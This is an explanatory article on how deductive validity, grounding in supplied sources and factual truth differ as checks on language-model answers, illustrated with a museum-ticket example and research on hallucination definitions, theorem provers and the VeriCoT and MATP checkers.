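# Deductive consistency, grounding in sources and factual truth: what each check on a language model's output establishes

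## Three questions about one answer: does it follow, do the sources say it, is it true?

A language model is a program, trained on a very large body of text, that writes by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. Chatbots, search summaries and research assistants run on such models, and all of them sometimes give fluent answers that contain errors. Anyone checking an answer can ask whether it follows from its premises, whether the documents supplied with the question support it, and whether it is true. Researchers have developed separate methods for each check, and an answer that passes one may fail the other two. Much of the literature still calls every failure a "hallucination", a word that different authors define in incompatible ways.

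### Twelve adults at the museum

A visitor asks the chatbot on a museum's website what twelve adults pay for admission. The chatbot searches its documents and finds a 2023 leaflet, which lists adult admission at 12 euros and a 25% discount for groups of ten or more. Since then the museum has raised the adult price to 14 euros and kept the discount. Twelve adults therefore now pay 126 euros, which is 12 × 14 = 168 euros minus 25%.

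Systems of this kind use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). In the basic version, as Aaron Tay describes it in *When is a Hallucination Not a Hallucination?* (2025), the system searches for passages relevant to the query and gives them to the model with an instruction to answer from them, and the model then writes its answer. The text the model receives with the question, here the leaflet, is its context. The model may also mix in what it learned in training, even when instructed to answer from the leaflet.

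A claim is a single statement from an answer that a reader can judge on its own. A premise is a statement that one assumes for the sake of a check, whether or not it is true. In logic, premises entail a conclusion if the conclusion is true in every situation where all the premises are true. An argument is valid if its premises entail its conclusion, and sound if its premises are also true. Researchers in language processing mostly use a looser relation, textual entailment, which holds when a person reading the text would take the claim to be true. The external referent of a claim is the thing in the world that the claim is about, or a record of that thing made independently of the answer under test. For the ticket question, the referent is the amount the desk now charges.

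Suppose the chatbot replies, "12 × 12 less 25% = 108." The arithmetic is right and both figures come from the leaflet, so the answer is valid and grounded, but it is false because one premise is out of date. A reader couldn't find the error by comparing the answer with the leaflet, because neither text shows that the premise is out of date. The claim would have been true if the chatbot had written that the group would pay 108 euros *at the 2023 prices*.

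Suppose instead that the chatbot replies only "126". That is the price the group will pay, but the leaflet entails 108, so a visitor who checks it will conclude that the chatbot was wrong. The new price may have been in the model's training data, or the model may have guessed. There is no argument to test because the reply gives no premises.

In a third reply, "144 less 25% = 118", the premises come from the leaflet but the subtraction is wrong, which a calculator is enough to show. A quarter of 144 is 36, which leaves 108.

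The oddest reply is "Adults pay 14, groups get 50% off, so 126." Those premises give a total of 84, so the step is invalid, even though 126 is the correct amount. Both premises conflict with the leaflet, but the 14-euro price is true and newer than the leaflet, while the 50% discount is wrong. A grader who checked only the total would miss both the invalid step and the wrong discount.

| Answer | Does it follow from its stated premises? | Does the leaflet support it? | Is the total true? |
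|---|---|---|---|
| "12 × 12 less 25% = 108" | Yes | Yes | No |
| "126", alone | No premises to test | No | Yes |
| "144 less 25% = 118" | No | Premises yes, total no | No |
| "Adults pay 14, groups get 50% off, so 126" | No (they give 84) | No | Yes |

The start-up Oumi tested Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries above its search results, for both accuracy and support from the linked sources. The New York Times requested the test, and its 2026 article also appeared in the Miami Herald as *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?* The test covered 4,326 searches using questions from SimpleQA, a public set of short factual questions with known answers. In February 2026 the overviews were correct 91% of the time, up from 85% the previous October. Over the same months, the share of correct answers whose links did not completely support them rose from 37% to 56%. By Oumi's count, only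 39% of the overviews were both correct and fully supported.

Oumi judged whether each overview answered the question correctly, but it judged sourcing on every claim in the overview. A summary with the right date and one unsourced detail therefore counts as correct but ungrounded, so the 56% figure overstates how often the requested fact itself lacked a source. Oumi used AI models for both judgments, with human checks on a small sample. Google objected that SimpleQA contains wrong answers and does not resemble what people search for. Errors in the answer key would distort the accuracy figure but would hardly affect the finding that the cited pages supported only 67% of individual claims.

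The Miami Herald text also describes individual cases. The BBC podcaster Thomas Germain published a blog post claiming he had won a hot-dog-eating championship that he had invented. A day later, Google ranked him first among hot-dog-eating technology journalists, citing the victory. That answer was grounded but false, like the 108 euros. Asked when Yo-Yo Ma entered the Classical Music Hall of Fame, Google reported no record of an induction, which contradicted the good source it linked to, the organization's list of members, where Ma was included. Google also said Bob Marley's home became a museum in 1987, but a newspaper of the time reported that it opened in May 1986. One of the pages Google linked to gave both years. That page is inconsistent, meaning that its statements cannot all be true together, and a reader can find support in it for either date.

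### How "faithful" and "factual" came apart

*Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) traces the term "hallucination" to computer vision, where it referred to useful techniques such as filling in detail that a low-resolution image lacked. Researchers on image captioning later used it for an error, the mention of objects that are not in the picture. In machine translation, according to *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025), it meant output unrelated to the source sentence. Both errors could be identified by comparing the output with the input, without checking facts about the world, so a translation could be false and still be good if the source sentence was false.

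Automatic summarization made the difference clear. For *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2020), Maynez, Narayan and colleagues had three trained annotators compare each of 500 BBC news articles with five single-sentence summaries, four from models and one by the journalist. The annotators marked every passage in the summaries that the article did not support. An intrinsic hallucination misrepresents material from the article, as when one model called Sadiq Khan, a candidate for mayor of London, a "former London mayor". An extrinsic hallucination adds material that the article lacks, such as the year 2016 for an election that the article doesn't date.

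By this standard, between 73% and 79% of the models' summaries contained hallucinations, as did 77% of the journalists' own. A reporter who adds a first name or a year from background knowledge has made no mistake, and 2016 was the right year. Maynez and colleagues therefore ran a second round, in which annotators could use Wikipedia and Google to judge whether the models' hallucinated summaries were true. For the best model, more than 90% of the hallucinations were erroneous. They call a summary faithful if the document supports it and factual if it is true of the world, and they call a true addition a "factual hallucination". They reported no consensus on whether a summary may contain such additions, but argued that it may if they make the summary better.

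The 90% figure helps explain why people took so long to separate the two notions. With the models of 2020, a claim's absence from the source was a good sign that it was false, so using one word for both problems caused little confusion. The Google results come from a different task, so the comparison is rough, but there we plainly can't infer that an unsupported claim is false. Most overviews gave the correct answer, and more than half of those also contained something the linked pages did not support.

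Researchers have never agreed on the vocabulary. "Factuality" can mean truth about the world, but as Ji and colleagues pointed out, some summarization researchers take the source document as the "fact", which makes factuality identical to faithfulness. Tay has found both senses in current benchmarks and gives the example of a model that answers that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris when the retrieved passage gives only its height and year of completion. The answer is factual in the first sense but not the second, because the passage doesn't include the tower's location.

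The meanings of "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" have also changed. For Ji and colleagues, an intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source, and an extrinsic one can be neither confirmed nor refuted from it. By that definition the bare "126" is intrinsic, and a remark that the museum has a rooftop café, which the leaflet doesn't mention, is extrinsic even if the café exists. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) instead calls text intrinsic if it is inconsistent with the input, and extrinsic if it is inconsistent with the model's training data. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) widens the extrinsic class to whatever contradicts the training data or external reality. A reported rate of "extrinsic hallucination" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which definition was used.

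### What authors mean by "hallucination"

Dictionaries define hallucination in terms of falsehood. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) quotes Merriam-Webster's entry, which describes a plausible response that is false or misleading. Researchers remain deeply divided over the definition, as two recent works on checking show.

*HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of long conversations, defines hallucination purely by groundedness. An output is hallucinated if neither the documents in the context nor the knowledge stored in the model supports it. The paper treats reasoning errors, retrieval errors and stale training data as separate failures. The 118 euros would therefore be a reasoning error, because the premises were good and the mistake was in the subtraction.

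In *Faithfulness-Aware Uncertainty Quantification for Fact-Checking the Output of Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues (2025) present FRANQ, a method for estimating whether claims in RAG answers are true. They argue that hallucination in RAG should mean factual inaccuracy, so a correct statement from outside the retrieved text should not count as one. Their reason is that false answers harm the people who ask questions, while true answers that lack a source seldom do. Tay, who writes about academic search, instead prefers an answer that stays with its sources even where they are mistaken, because a scholar can then look up the citation and find the mistake.

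Bang and colleagues defend the source-based meaning on different grounds. Judging truth requires an authority outside the model, and people may dispute which authority to trust. Checking an output against the input and the training data does not, in principle, require such an authority. Their example is a model whose training ended in September 2023 and which names Tokyo as the host of the latest Summer Olympics. That has been false since the 2024 Paris games, but it matches the training data, so they do not call it a hallucination. If a supplied document places the 2024 games on Mars and the user asks where they took place according to the document, "Paris" is a hallucination, even though the games were held there. The proposal is hard to apply because outsiders rarely have a model's training data, and Bang and colleagues have to assume that it includes Wikipedia. Fan and colleagues reply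 that an output that conflicts with Wikipedia may still agree with other training data.

Some authors avoid the conflict by assuming that the source material is correct. Qi, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs' Assessment of Mixed-Context Hallucination Through the Lens of Summarization*, assume that their news articles are correct, so a summary cannot be both faithful and false. Kalai and colleagues define hallucinations as plausible falsehoods. They note that their lower bound on errors also covers the rival definition, "not grounded in the training data", because they assume that the training data contain only valid statements. Both assumptions are reasonable for the purposes of those papers, but neither holds when the source is something like an outdated leaflet.

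In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) add the condition that a wrong answer is a hallucination only if the model expresses no doubt, so "I'm not sure, but maybe 108" would not qualify. They examined 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title, published at five major conferences between 2021 and 2025, and found that 35% defined the word as a confident or plausible error. Of the 24 first authors who answered their survey, 23 agreed that hallucination and expressed uncertainty should be kept separate, and four had done so in their own work.

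Applied to two of the museum answers, each stated without hesitation, the definitions give opposite results.

| Authors | A hallucination is | "12 × 12 less 25% = 108" | "126", alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maynez and colleagues | text the source does not support | No | Yes |
| Bang and colleagues | text inconsistent with the input or training data | No | Yes |
| Fan and colleagues | text that neither context nor stored knowledge supports | No | Only if the model had not learned the new price |
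| Fadeeva and colleagues | a factually wrong statement | Yes | No |
| Kim and colleagues | a wrong answer given without expressed doubt | Yes | No |

A developer might reduce hallucinations, in the sense used by Maynez and colleagues, by training the chatbot to repeat the leaflet more strictly. The chatbot would then answer "108 euros" more often.

Liu and colleagues propose to end the quarrel by making the yardstick explicit. Their example is a model that reads a passage placing Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street and then, asked where Holmes lives, replies that he is fictional and has no real address. A summarization researcher might call that a hallucination and a question-answering researcher might not. In their scheme an evaluator first fixes a reference world *W*, which may be a document, a database or a simulated environment, and a policy *P* for settling conflicts between sources.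 For an input *x*, a function *T* then gives every claim *c* in the answer one of three values:

*T*<sub>*W,P*</sub>(*x*, *c*) ∈ {true, false, unknown}

The answer contains a hallucination if at least one of its claims is false relative to *W*. With the leaflet as *W*, 108 is true and 126 is false; with the desk's current prices as *W*, 108 is false and 126 is true. The rooftop café is unknown relative to the leaflet, so it doesn't count as a hallucination, although the older definitions class it as an extrinsic one. To get the older verdict, the evaluator must stipulate that the leaflet is complete and that whatever it omits is false. The scheme does force people to state what they measured. But it uses the same letter for a document and the world, which obscures the fact that the evaluator already has the leaflet but must find out the current price.

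Others would drop the word "hallucination". Maleki, Padmanabhan and Dutta (2024), in *AI Hallucinations*, searched fourteen databases for definitions and found no consistent use. In psychiatry a hallucination is a perception without an external stimulus, but a language model that misstates a price has perceived nothing. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) reports a related philosophical objection that the model is indifferent to truth and so cannot be misperceiving it. The usual substitutes are "fabrication" and "confabulation"; in one survey of researchers that Kim and colleagues cite, about 40% preferred "fabrication". Neither term makes clear whether the output is being judged against its source or against the facts.

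Below, an argument is *valid* if its premises entail its conclusion. A claim is *grounded* if the context or the cited source supports it, which many papers call "faithful". A claim is *factually true* if it agrees with how things are, whatever any document contains. "Hallucination" appears only where a particular author uses the word, and that author's meaning is given with it.

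## Whether a conclusion follows from its premises

A statement can be consistent with the museum's 2023 leaflet without following from it. The leaflet implies that twelve adults pay 108 euros in total, but it neither implies nor rules out that the museum has a rooftop café. Both statements would pass a check that looks only for contradictions, and so would most of what a chatbot might invent about the building.

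### Consistency and entailment

Logicians define consistency and entailment in terms of situations. A situation makes each statement under discussion either true or false. Statements are consistent if at least one situation makes all of them true. Premises *P* entail a conclusion *C*, written *P* ⊨ *C*, if *C* is true in every situation where all the premises are true.

For the ticket question, the premises in full are:

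1. An adult ticket costs 12 euros.
2. A group of ten or more pays the sum of its tickets less 25%, and nothing else.
3. The visitors are a group of twelve adults.

The leaflet doesn't contain the words "and nothing else". Without them, the figure of 108 doesn't strictly follow, because a compulsory cloakroom fee would be consistent with the advertised discount of 25%. Most everyday arguments rely on unstated premises like this one. Readers fill them in without noticing, but an argument fails a strict check until someone states the missing premise.

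To classify a claim, one asks whether the premises and the claim could all be true together, then whether the premises and the claim's negation could.

| Claim | Premises and claim consistent? | Premises and negation consistent? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| The group pays 108 euros | Yes | No | Follows |
| The group pays 126 euros | No | Yes | Contradicted |
| The museum has a rooftop café | Yes | Yes | Undetermined |
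| Any claim at all, if the leaflet also gives the adult price as 14 euros | No | No | The premises are inconsistent |

The premises are consistent with there being a café and with there being none. So two claims can contradict each other even if each is consistent with the premises. Two claims that both follow from consistent premises cannot contradict each other.

### The refutation test

Entailment fails only if some situation makes the premises true and the conclusion false, and in that situation the negation of the conclusion is true. Hence:

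*P* ⊨ *C* exactly when *P* together with not-*C* is inconsistent.

We can test a conclusion by assuming that it is false and looking for a contradiction. Suppose the group does not pay 108 euros. By premises 1 and 3, its tickets add up to 12 × 12 = 144 euros. Because twelve is more than ten, premise 2 takes off 36 euros, leaving 108. The group would have to both pay and not pay 108 euros, which is impossible, so the conclusion follows.

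The claim about the café fails the same test. A museum could have these prices, a bare roof and no café, and then all three premises would be true and the claim false. Such a situation is a counterexample, and one is enough to show that a claim does not follow from its premises.

When every statement is either true or false, a person can list the possible situations. Let *G* stand for "the group has at least ten members" and *D* for "the group gets the discount". The premises are *G* and "if *G* then *D*", and the conclusion is *D*. *G* and *D* can be true or false in four combinations. The premise *G* excludes the two in which *G* is false, and "if *G* then *D*" excludes the one in which *G* is true and *D* is false. Only the combination in which both are true remains, and the negated conclusion, "not *D*", excludes it, so the conclusion follows from the premises.

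### What the test costs

This test uses only the premises and the conclusion, so nobody needs to contact the museum. Two people who agree on how to write the premises and conclusion down must reach the same verdict. That verdict won't change over time, so in ten years 108 will still follow from the 2023 leaflet. The test can still take a long time to compute, depending mainly on whether someone has already written out a proof.

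A formal proof is a list of lines, each of which is either a premise or the result of applying a fixed rule to earlier lines. A program can check it line by line, in time roughly proportional to its length. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, who works at the AI company Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with the company's model Claude. He published the proof as roughly 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language for writing and checking proofs. That is far more than any human could check, but according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, Lean's developers announced the next day that the code had passed and that they had full confidence in the proof.

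The relevant length is that of the formal proof, which is usually much longer than the human one. Mathematicians call the ratio of the two lengths the de Bruijn factor, a term the computer scientist Lance Fortnow discusses in his blog post *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (Computational Complexity, 2026). The start-up Axiom Math recently translated the Stacks Project, a large reference work on algebraic geometry, into Lean. According to Mehta's *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics*, about 7,654 pages became some 16 million lines, or around 2,100 lines a page.

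Without a written proof, a program has to search. Thirty true-or-false statements allow more than a billion situations, and each further statement doubles the number. Complexity theorists call a method efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the input. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that have an efficient method. NP is the class in which every "yes" has a short certificate that a program can check efficiently. Whether a claim *fails* to follow is a question in NP, because a counterexample is such a certificate. Whether it *does* follow is a question in coNP, the class in which every "no" has such a certificate. This question is "coNP-complete", meaning that an efficient method for it would yield one for every problem in coNP. It would also yield one for every problem in NP, so such a method exists only if P = NP. Most researchers doubt that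 P = NP, but nobody has proved or disproved it. Fortnow writes in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that if P did equal NP, one could efficiently find a proof of any theorem whose formal proof is not too long.

Many researchers also believed a stronger hypothesis, which AI refuted in October 2026. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a list of conditions can all be true together when each condition requires at least one of three simple statements, or of their negations, to hold. A program can rewrite the refutation test for true-or-false statements in this form, at the price of some extra variables. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi introduced in 1999, held that for some constant *c* > 0 every algorithm for 3-SAT with *n* variables needs time 2<sup>*cn*</sup>. As Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's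 *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), OpenAI's new algorithm handles *n* variables and *m* conditions in time

(*n* + *m*)<sup>*O*(1)</sup> · 2<sup>*O*(*n* log log *n* / √(log *n*))</sup>

The exponent grows slightly more slowly than *n*, so no constant *c* can satisfy the hypothesis. Anthropic's *A 2<sup>o(n)</sup> Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) also refutes it, with an algorithm discovered by one of the company's internal models. Checking entailment is therefore believed to take less time in the worst case than previously thought. But the bound still grows faster than any fixed power of *n*, so P versus NP remains open.

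Researchers disagree about the practical value of the result. Ryan Williams of MIT, a long-standing sceptic of the hypothesis, said in AFP's *Shock, vindication, regret* that it might make computing much more efficient in a great many settings. Fortnow predicts that no version of the algorithm will ever beat conflict-driven clause learning, the technique inside today's solvers. These programs decide whether a set of formulas can all be true together. They guess values one at a time, and whenever a guess leads to a contradiction, they record a new condition that prevents the same mistake. A rough calculation favors Fortnow's prediction, at least for the algorithm as it stands. If the constants hidden in the *O* are set to 1 and logarithms are base 2, the new bound is no better than trying every situation for any formula with between 16 and 65,536 variables.

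Existing solvers can already handle many problems that look intractable in theory. *How Hard, Really, is SAT?* (2016) discusses how Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek used a solver to answer an old question about Pythagorean triples, which are whole numbers such as 3, 4 and 5 where the squares of the smaller two add up to the square of the largest. The question was whether all the whole numbers can be colored red or blue so that no triple has a single color. They showed that this is impossible, because the conditions for such a coloring already contradict one another for the numbers up to 7,825.

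Statements about "all" or "some" members of an unlimited collection need first-order logic, where no table can list every situation. Kurt Gödel proved in 1929 that whenever a conclusion follows in this logic, it has a finite proof, so a program that works through all possible proofs will eventually find one. If the conclusion doesn't follow, the program may run forever. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed independently in 1936 that no program can avoid this in every case, so entailment in first-order logic is only "semi-decidable". In practice, a prover stops at a time limit. If it has found neither a proof nor a counterexample by then, whether the claim follows remains unknown. These limits don't matter for an admission leaflet, which has only a handful of premises. The harder task there is turning the sentences into the right formulas.

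### Valid arguments from bad premises

The argument for 108 euros passes the test but is not sound, because premise 1 is out of date. The test can show that the conclusion is true if the premises are, but someone still has to check whether the premises are true.

Inconsistent premises do more damage, because every claim follows from them. Suppose a retrieval system fetches both the 2023 leaflet and the current price list, and the checker takes both as premises without their dates. It then follows that an adult ticket costs both 12 and 14 euros, so 12 = 14. Subtracting 12 from both sides and halving gives 0 = 1, and multiplying that by any number shows that the number equals zero. All numbers are therefore equal, and the group pays 108 euros, 126 euros and every other amount. Claims unrelated to numbers follow as well. The refutation test checks whether the premises and "there is no café"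 can all be true together. They can't, because the premises already contradict each other, so the test accepts the claim that there is a café.

Some logicians have designed "paraconsistent" systems, in which a contradiction does not entail everything, but these give up some ordinary inferences. A simpler precaution is to test the premises for consistency first and give no verdict if they are inconsistent. This test catches two conflicting prices, but not an outdated price that conflicts with nothing else on the page.

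A check for deductive consistency also does not detect fiction. "Sherlock Holmes lives in Baker Street" and "Baker Street is in London" together imply that Holmes lives in London, and adding thousands more premises from the stories would not make him real. A chatbot that invented a museum, with opening hours and a price list, could answer every question about it with valid arguments from consistent premises. Coherence alone does not establish truth, because many incompatible stories are equally coherent.

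An invalid argument can also have a true conclusion, as in the reply that combined a 14-euro ticket with a 50% discount and still reached the correct answer, 126. A failed validity check is therefore evidence against the argument but doesn't establish whether its conclusion is true.

### Right answers with flawed reasoning

*Beyond Correctness* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured how often language models give a right answer without a valid argument for it. The study used 1,083 reasoning tasks from three collections. Each task has a set of premises and a conclusion that either follows from them or contradicts them. Ten models, from GPT-3.5 to DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini, reasoned through each task step by step and then answered "true" or "false", which produced 10,830 answers with their reasoning.

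The MATP system first has GPT-4o translate the premises, the conclusion and every reasoning step into first-order logic. Vampire, an automatic theorem prover that works by refutation, then labels each step "true" if it follows from the premises, "false" if its negation follows, and "unknown" if neither does. If both follow, the premises are inconsistent and the system reports an error. Finally, MATP collects the steps that follow from the premises and add something new, and checks whether these steps alone prove or disprove the conclusion.

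This last stage separates right answers with a proof from those without one. Some models included a faulty step that the proof didn't need. Others made only correct statements, but those statements did not prove the answer. For example, when asked whether Fiona is not big, GPT-3.5 proved that Anne is big and happened to give the right answer. Others invented a premise to fill a gap. In one case of the opposite failure, GPT-4o correctly derived that Bob is white but then answered the question wrongly.

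To test the system itself, three of the researchers labeled the steps in 600 answers by hand. The scores below are macro F1, which runs from 0 to 100, gives the three labels equal weight, and penalizes both missed and mistaken labels. For comparison, Zheng and colleagues asked GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 to judge the same steps without a prover.

| Collection | Tasks | MATP | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-R1 | Answers MATP could not analyze |
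|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProntoQA-OOD (artificial sentences) | 384 | 94 | 48 | 61 | 1.0% |
| ProofWriter (simple rules and facts) | 344 | 91 | 49 | 42 | 1.2% |
| FOLIO (human-written, about real things) | 355 | 84 | 45 | 38 | 31.9% |

The prover helps. The models without it often rejected correct steps that left part of the inference implicit, and they confused "false" with "unknown". In a separate test, the researchers took 200 correct chains of reasoning and corrupted most of them by inserting false steps, removing necessary ones, or both. MATP classified 99% of the 200 correctly, compared with 81% for GPT-4o and 90% for DeepSeek-R1.

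Of the ten models tested, those trained for reasoning did best. On ProntoQA-OOD, more than 96% of DeepSeek-R1's responses had a correct answer, no incorrect steps and a complete proof. General models such as the small Llama 3.1 were about as accurate but often gave no valid proof. Accuracy on ProntoQA-OOD carries little information because every conclusion in it follows from its premises, so a model that always answered "true" would score 100%. All ten models are well behind current ones, so the study is better evidence that answer accuracy can hide bad reasoning than of how often it does so now.

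MATP's design limits what one can conclude about checking a live chatbot. When Vampire's result for the conclusion differs from the answer key, MATP translates again, on the assumption that the translation or the key is wrong, for up to three attempts in all. Someone checking a new answer has no key and so can't use this safeguard. The high failure rate on FOLIO, which comes mainly from translation errors, shows how often the safeguard is needed for natural language.

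FOLIO also depends on background knowledge that the premises leave out. If a model uses the unstated fact that a low price is not a high one, the prover labels the step "unknown" and MATP counts it as an error. That verdict is correct by the definition of entailment, even though the step is true and human readers would accept it.

### Mathematics and written rules

Mathematicians expect a proof to need nothing beyond accepted axioms and definitions. A theorem is a statement that follows from those axioms, so anyone who accepts them can treat a valid proof as sound. The only remaining doubt about the premises is whether the axioms are consistent. Gödel showed that nobody can prove this from the axioms alone unless they are inconsistent, but a century of use has produced no contradiction.

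A proof checker can therefore give mathematicians nearly all they want, provided it checks the right thing. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* asks anyone announcing a verified proof to confirm that the code compiles, that the compiled files include the main theorem, and that the proof uses only Lean's standard axioms. Without the last condition, an author, human or machine, could add the theorem itself as an axiom, or add a contradiction, from which any theorem follows.

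OpenAI's release of 722 mathematics manuscripts in October 2026 shows the value and limits of such checking. About 45% of them came with Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog by mathematicians who work with the language. OpenAI later withdrew three papers, none of which had any code, over a sign error of the kind that a checker catches and a tired reader may miss.

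The 45% is nevertheless higher than the share of main results that Lean has confirmed. According to a passage of the blog post quoted on Mastodon by theHigherGeometer (2026), 290 theorems have code, but for around 38 of them (13%) the code does not state the paper's main theorem. Paper 194 proves Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had not promised more than code to accompany each paper. The mismatch is milder for the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which the Lean proof still refutes, though with a slightly weaker bound than the paper's.

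Human experts must therefore now compare the formal statement with the theorem in the paper. In November 2026 a committee of five physicists accepted OpenAI's proof that Yang–Mills theory, which describes some of the fundamental forces, is mathematically well defined. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that they confirmed that the Lean code, about a million lines, corresponded to the problem. They did not claim to fully understand the 1,147-page proof in ordinary mathematical prose. Lean itself has had bugs, including one that affected the soundness of its kernel, the small core program that does the checking. Programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages because the same bug is unlikely to occur in all of them.

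Decisions under a written rule are similar, because the rule determines the right answer. If a statute grants an allowance to every household with two children and an income below a fixed limit, a household that meets both conditions is entitled to it. Mehta mentions that researchers in France have used formal verification, the same kind of proof checking applied to software, to find bugs in a program that calculates family benefits. Two premises still need checking against the world: that the rule is now in force, and that the household's children and income are as the file states.

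The museum's discount is a rule of this kind, and it did not change when prices went up. It follows from the 2023 leaflet that twelve adults qualify for 25% off, and that argument is still sound today.

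## Translating prose into logic so that a solver can check it

A solver can test whether 108 euros follows from the museum's leaflet only after someone has turned the leaflet and the answer into formulas. A person can do this by hand for a few lines about ticket prices. For longer or more frequent checks, researchers have a language model do the translation, a process called autoformalization. The solver's verdict on the formulas is exact, but the steps before and after it depend on a language model, so the verdict can be correct for formulas that don't match the user's original question.

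### How VeriCoT checks an argument

*VERICOT* (Feng, Weir and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that checks a chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out to reach an answer. VeriCoT goes through the reasoning one step at a time and keeps a list of accepted formulas, which starts empty.

1. A language model translates the step into first-order logic, in a format that the solver Z3 can read. It reuses the vocabulary of earlier steps and adds to it where necessary. If several attempts fail, VeriCoT labels the step "untranslatable".
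2. Z3 tests whether the accepted formulas contradict the step. If they do, VeriCoT records a contradiction and goes on to the next step.
3. Z3 tests whether the accepted formulas entail the step. If they do, the step joins the list.
4. If the step neither follows nor conflicts, the language model proposes premises that might support it, using the question, a source document or common sense. VeriCoT translates these too, discards any that contradict the list, and repeats the entailment test. If the step now follows, it joins the list together with its new premises. If not, VeriCoT labels it "ungrounded".
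5. A model acting as a judge can then read the premises. It decides whether the document supports those that came from the document, and whether the common-sense ones are acceptable.

An argument passes if its premises are consistent and every step follows from them. The user also gets the premises in English, so they can see what they must believe to accept the argument.

### Charlie, born in 2005

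Feng and colleagues illustrate the method with a question about benefits. A document states that a child qualifies if they are under 21 and live with their parent. The question is whether Charlie, who was born in 2005 and lives with his parent Bob, qualifies in 2023. The model answers in four steps.

| Step | Does it follow from the list so far? | Premise that the model adds | Origin of the premise |
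|---|---|---|---|
| Charlie was born in 2005 and lives with his parent Bob | Undetermined | The same statement | Question |
| Charlie is at most 18 in 2023 | Undetermined | A person's age is at most the current year minus the birth year | Common sense |
| A child of 18 or younger who lives with a parent qualifies | Undetermined | A child under 21 who lives with a parent qualifies | Document |
| Charlie qualifies in 2023 | Yes | None | |

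Each added premise is enough for its step. Since 2023 − 2005 = 18, the age rule implies that Charlie is at most 18. Anyone at most 18 is under 21, so the third step follows from the document's rule. The conclusion then follows without another premise.

Suppose the second step had been "Charlie is at most 15 in 2023". This step is consistent with the premises but does not follow from them. The age rule sets an upper limit of 18 on Charlie's age and no lower limit, so he could be 10, which would make the step true, or 17, which would make it false. Feng and colleagues write that VeriCoT would report an inconsistency because the age rule contradicts the step, but the rule and the step can both be true.

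A contradiction would require a lower limit, such as "a person's age is at least the current year minus the birth year, minus one". Charlie would then have to be 17 or 18, which rules out "at most 15". Human readers know both limits and can see that the step is false, but Z3 has only the formulas on the list. VeriCoT tests for contradictions before it looks for premises, so it would report this one only if an earlier step had added the lower limit to the list.

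VeriCoT rejects a contradicted step immediately but sends an undetermined one to a language model that tries to find support for it. The attempt should normally fail, and VeriCoT then labels the step "ungrounded". But the model could propose the false premise that a person's age is at most the current year minus the birth year, minus three. This premise contradicts nothing on the list and makes "at most 15" follow, so only the judge in the last stage could reject it.

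### What a pass is worth

Feng and colleagues tested VeriCoT on reasoning by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024. Besides ProofWriter's simple rules and facts, they used biomedical questions with research abstracts (BioASQ) and questions about tax law (SARA). In the table, the pass rate is the share of arguments that VeriCoT accepted, and precision is the share of accepted arguments whose final answer was correct. Task accuracy is the share of all answers that were correct. The last column is calculated from these three figures.

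| Test set | Pass rate | Precision | Task accuracy | Correct answers among rejected arguments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter | 45.2% | 94.1% | 75.8% | 61% |
| BioASQ | 25.3% | 84.3% | 81.4% | 80% |
| SARA | 15.2% | 87.0% | 80.0% | 79% |

Out of 1,000 tax answers, VeriCoT would pass 152, of which about 132 are right. It would reject 848, of which about 668 are right, so a rejection doesn't justify treating an answer as wrong. Someone who used only the answers that passed would make fewer mistakes but lose more than 80% of the correct answers. A checker with a low pass rate and high precision therefore suits a user who has another way to handle the rejected answers, such as a human expert.

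Passing VeriCoT's check raises the chance that an answer is correct from 76% to 94% on ProofWriter, but by only about three percentage points on BioASQ, where an answer that fails is nearly as likely to be right as one that passes. These precision figures cover only final answers, so they do not show how often VeriCoT accepted a bad argument that happened to reach a correct answer.

Feng and colleagues also gave the model VeriCoT's feedback and asked it to revise its reasoning. On ProofWriter, the pass rate rose from 45.2% to 60.1%, while task accuracy fell from 75.8% to 74.1%. On the other two datasets, the pass rate rose by 8 and 10 points and accuracy by about one point. The revisions mostly made the arguments easier to verify and did much less to improve the answers.

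### Formulas that mean something else

Suppose a model translates the museum's discount as "if the group has more than ten members, it gets 25% off", when the leaflet gives the discount to groups of ten or more. For twelve adults the mistake makes no difference, and the solver confirms 108 euros. But a group of exactly ten loses a discount it is entitled to. The formula is well formed, so nothing in the solver's output reveals the error.

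The Charlie example contains a similar gap. The last step is about 2023, but its formula, *Qualifies(charlie)*, doesn't include the year. This causes no error as long as every question is about 2023. If the conversation moved on to 2030, when Charlie will be 24 or 25, the formula would still imply that he qualifies.

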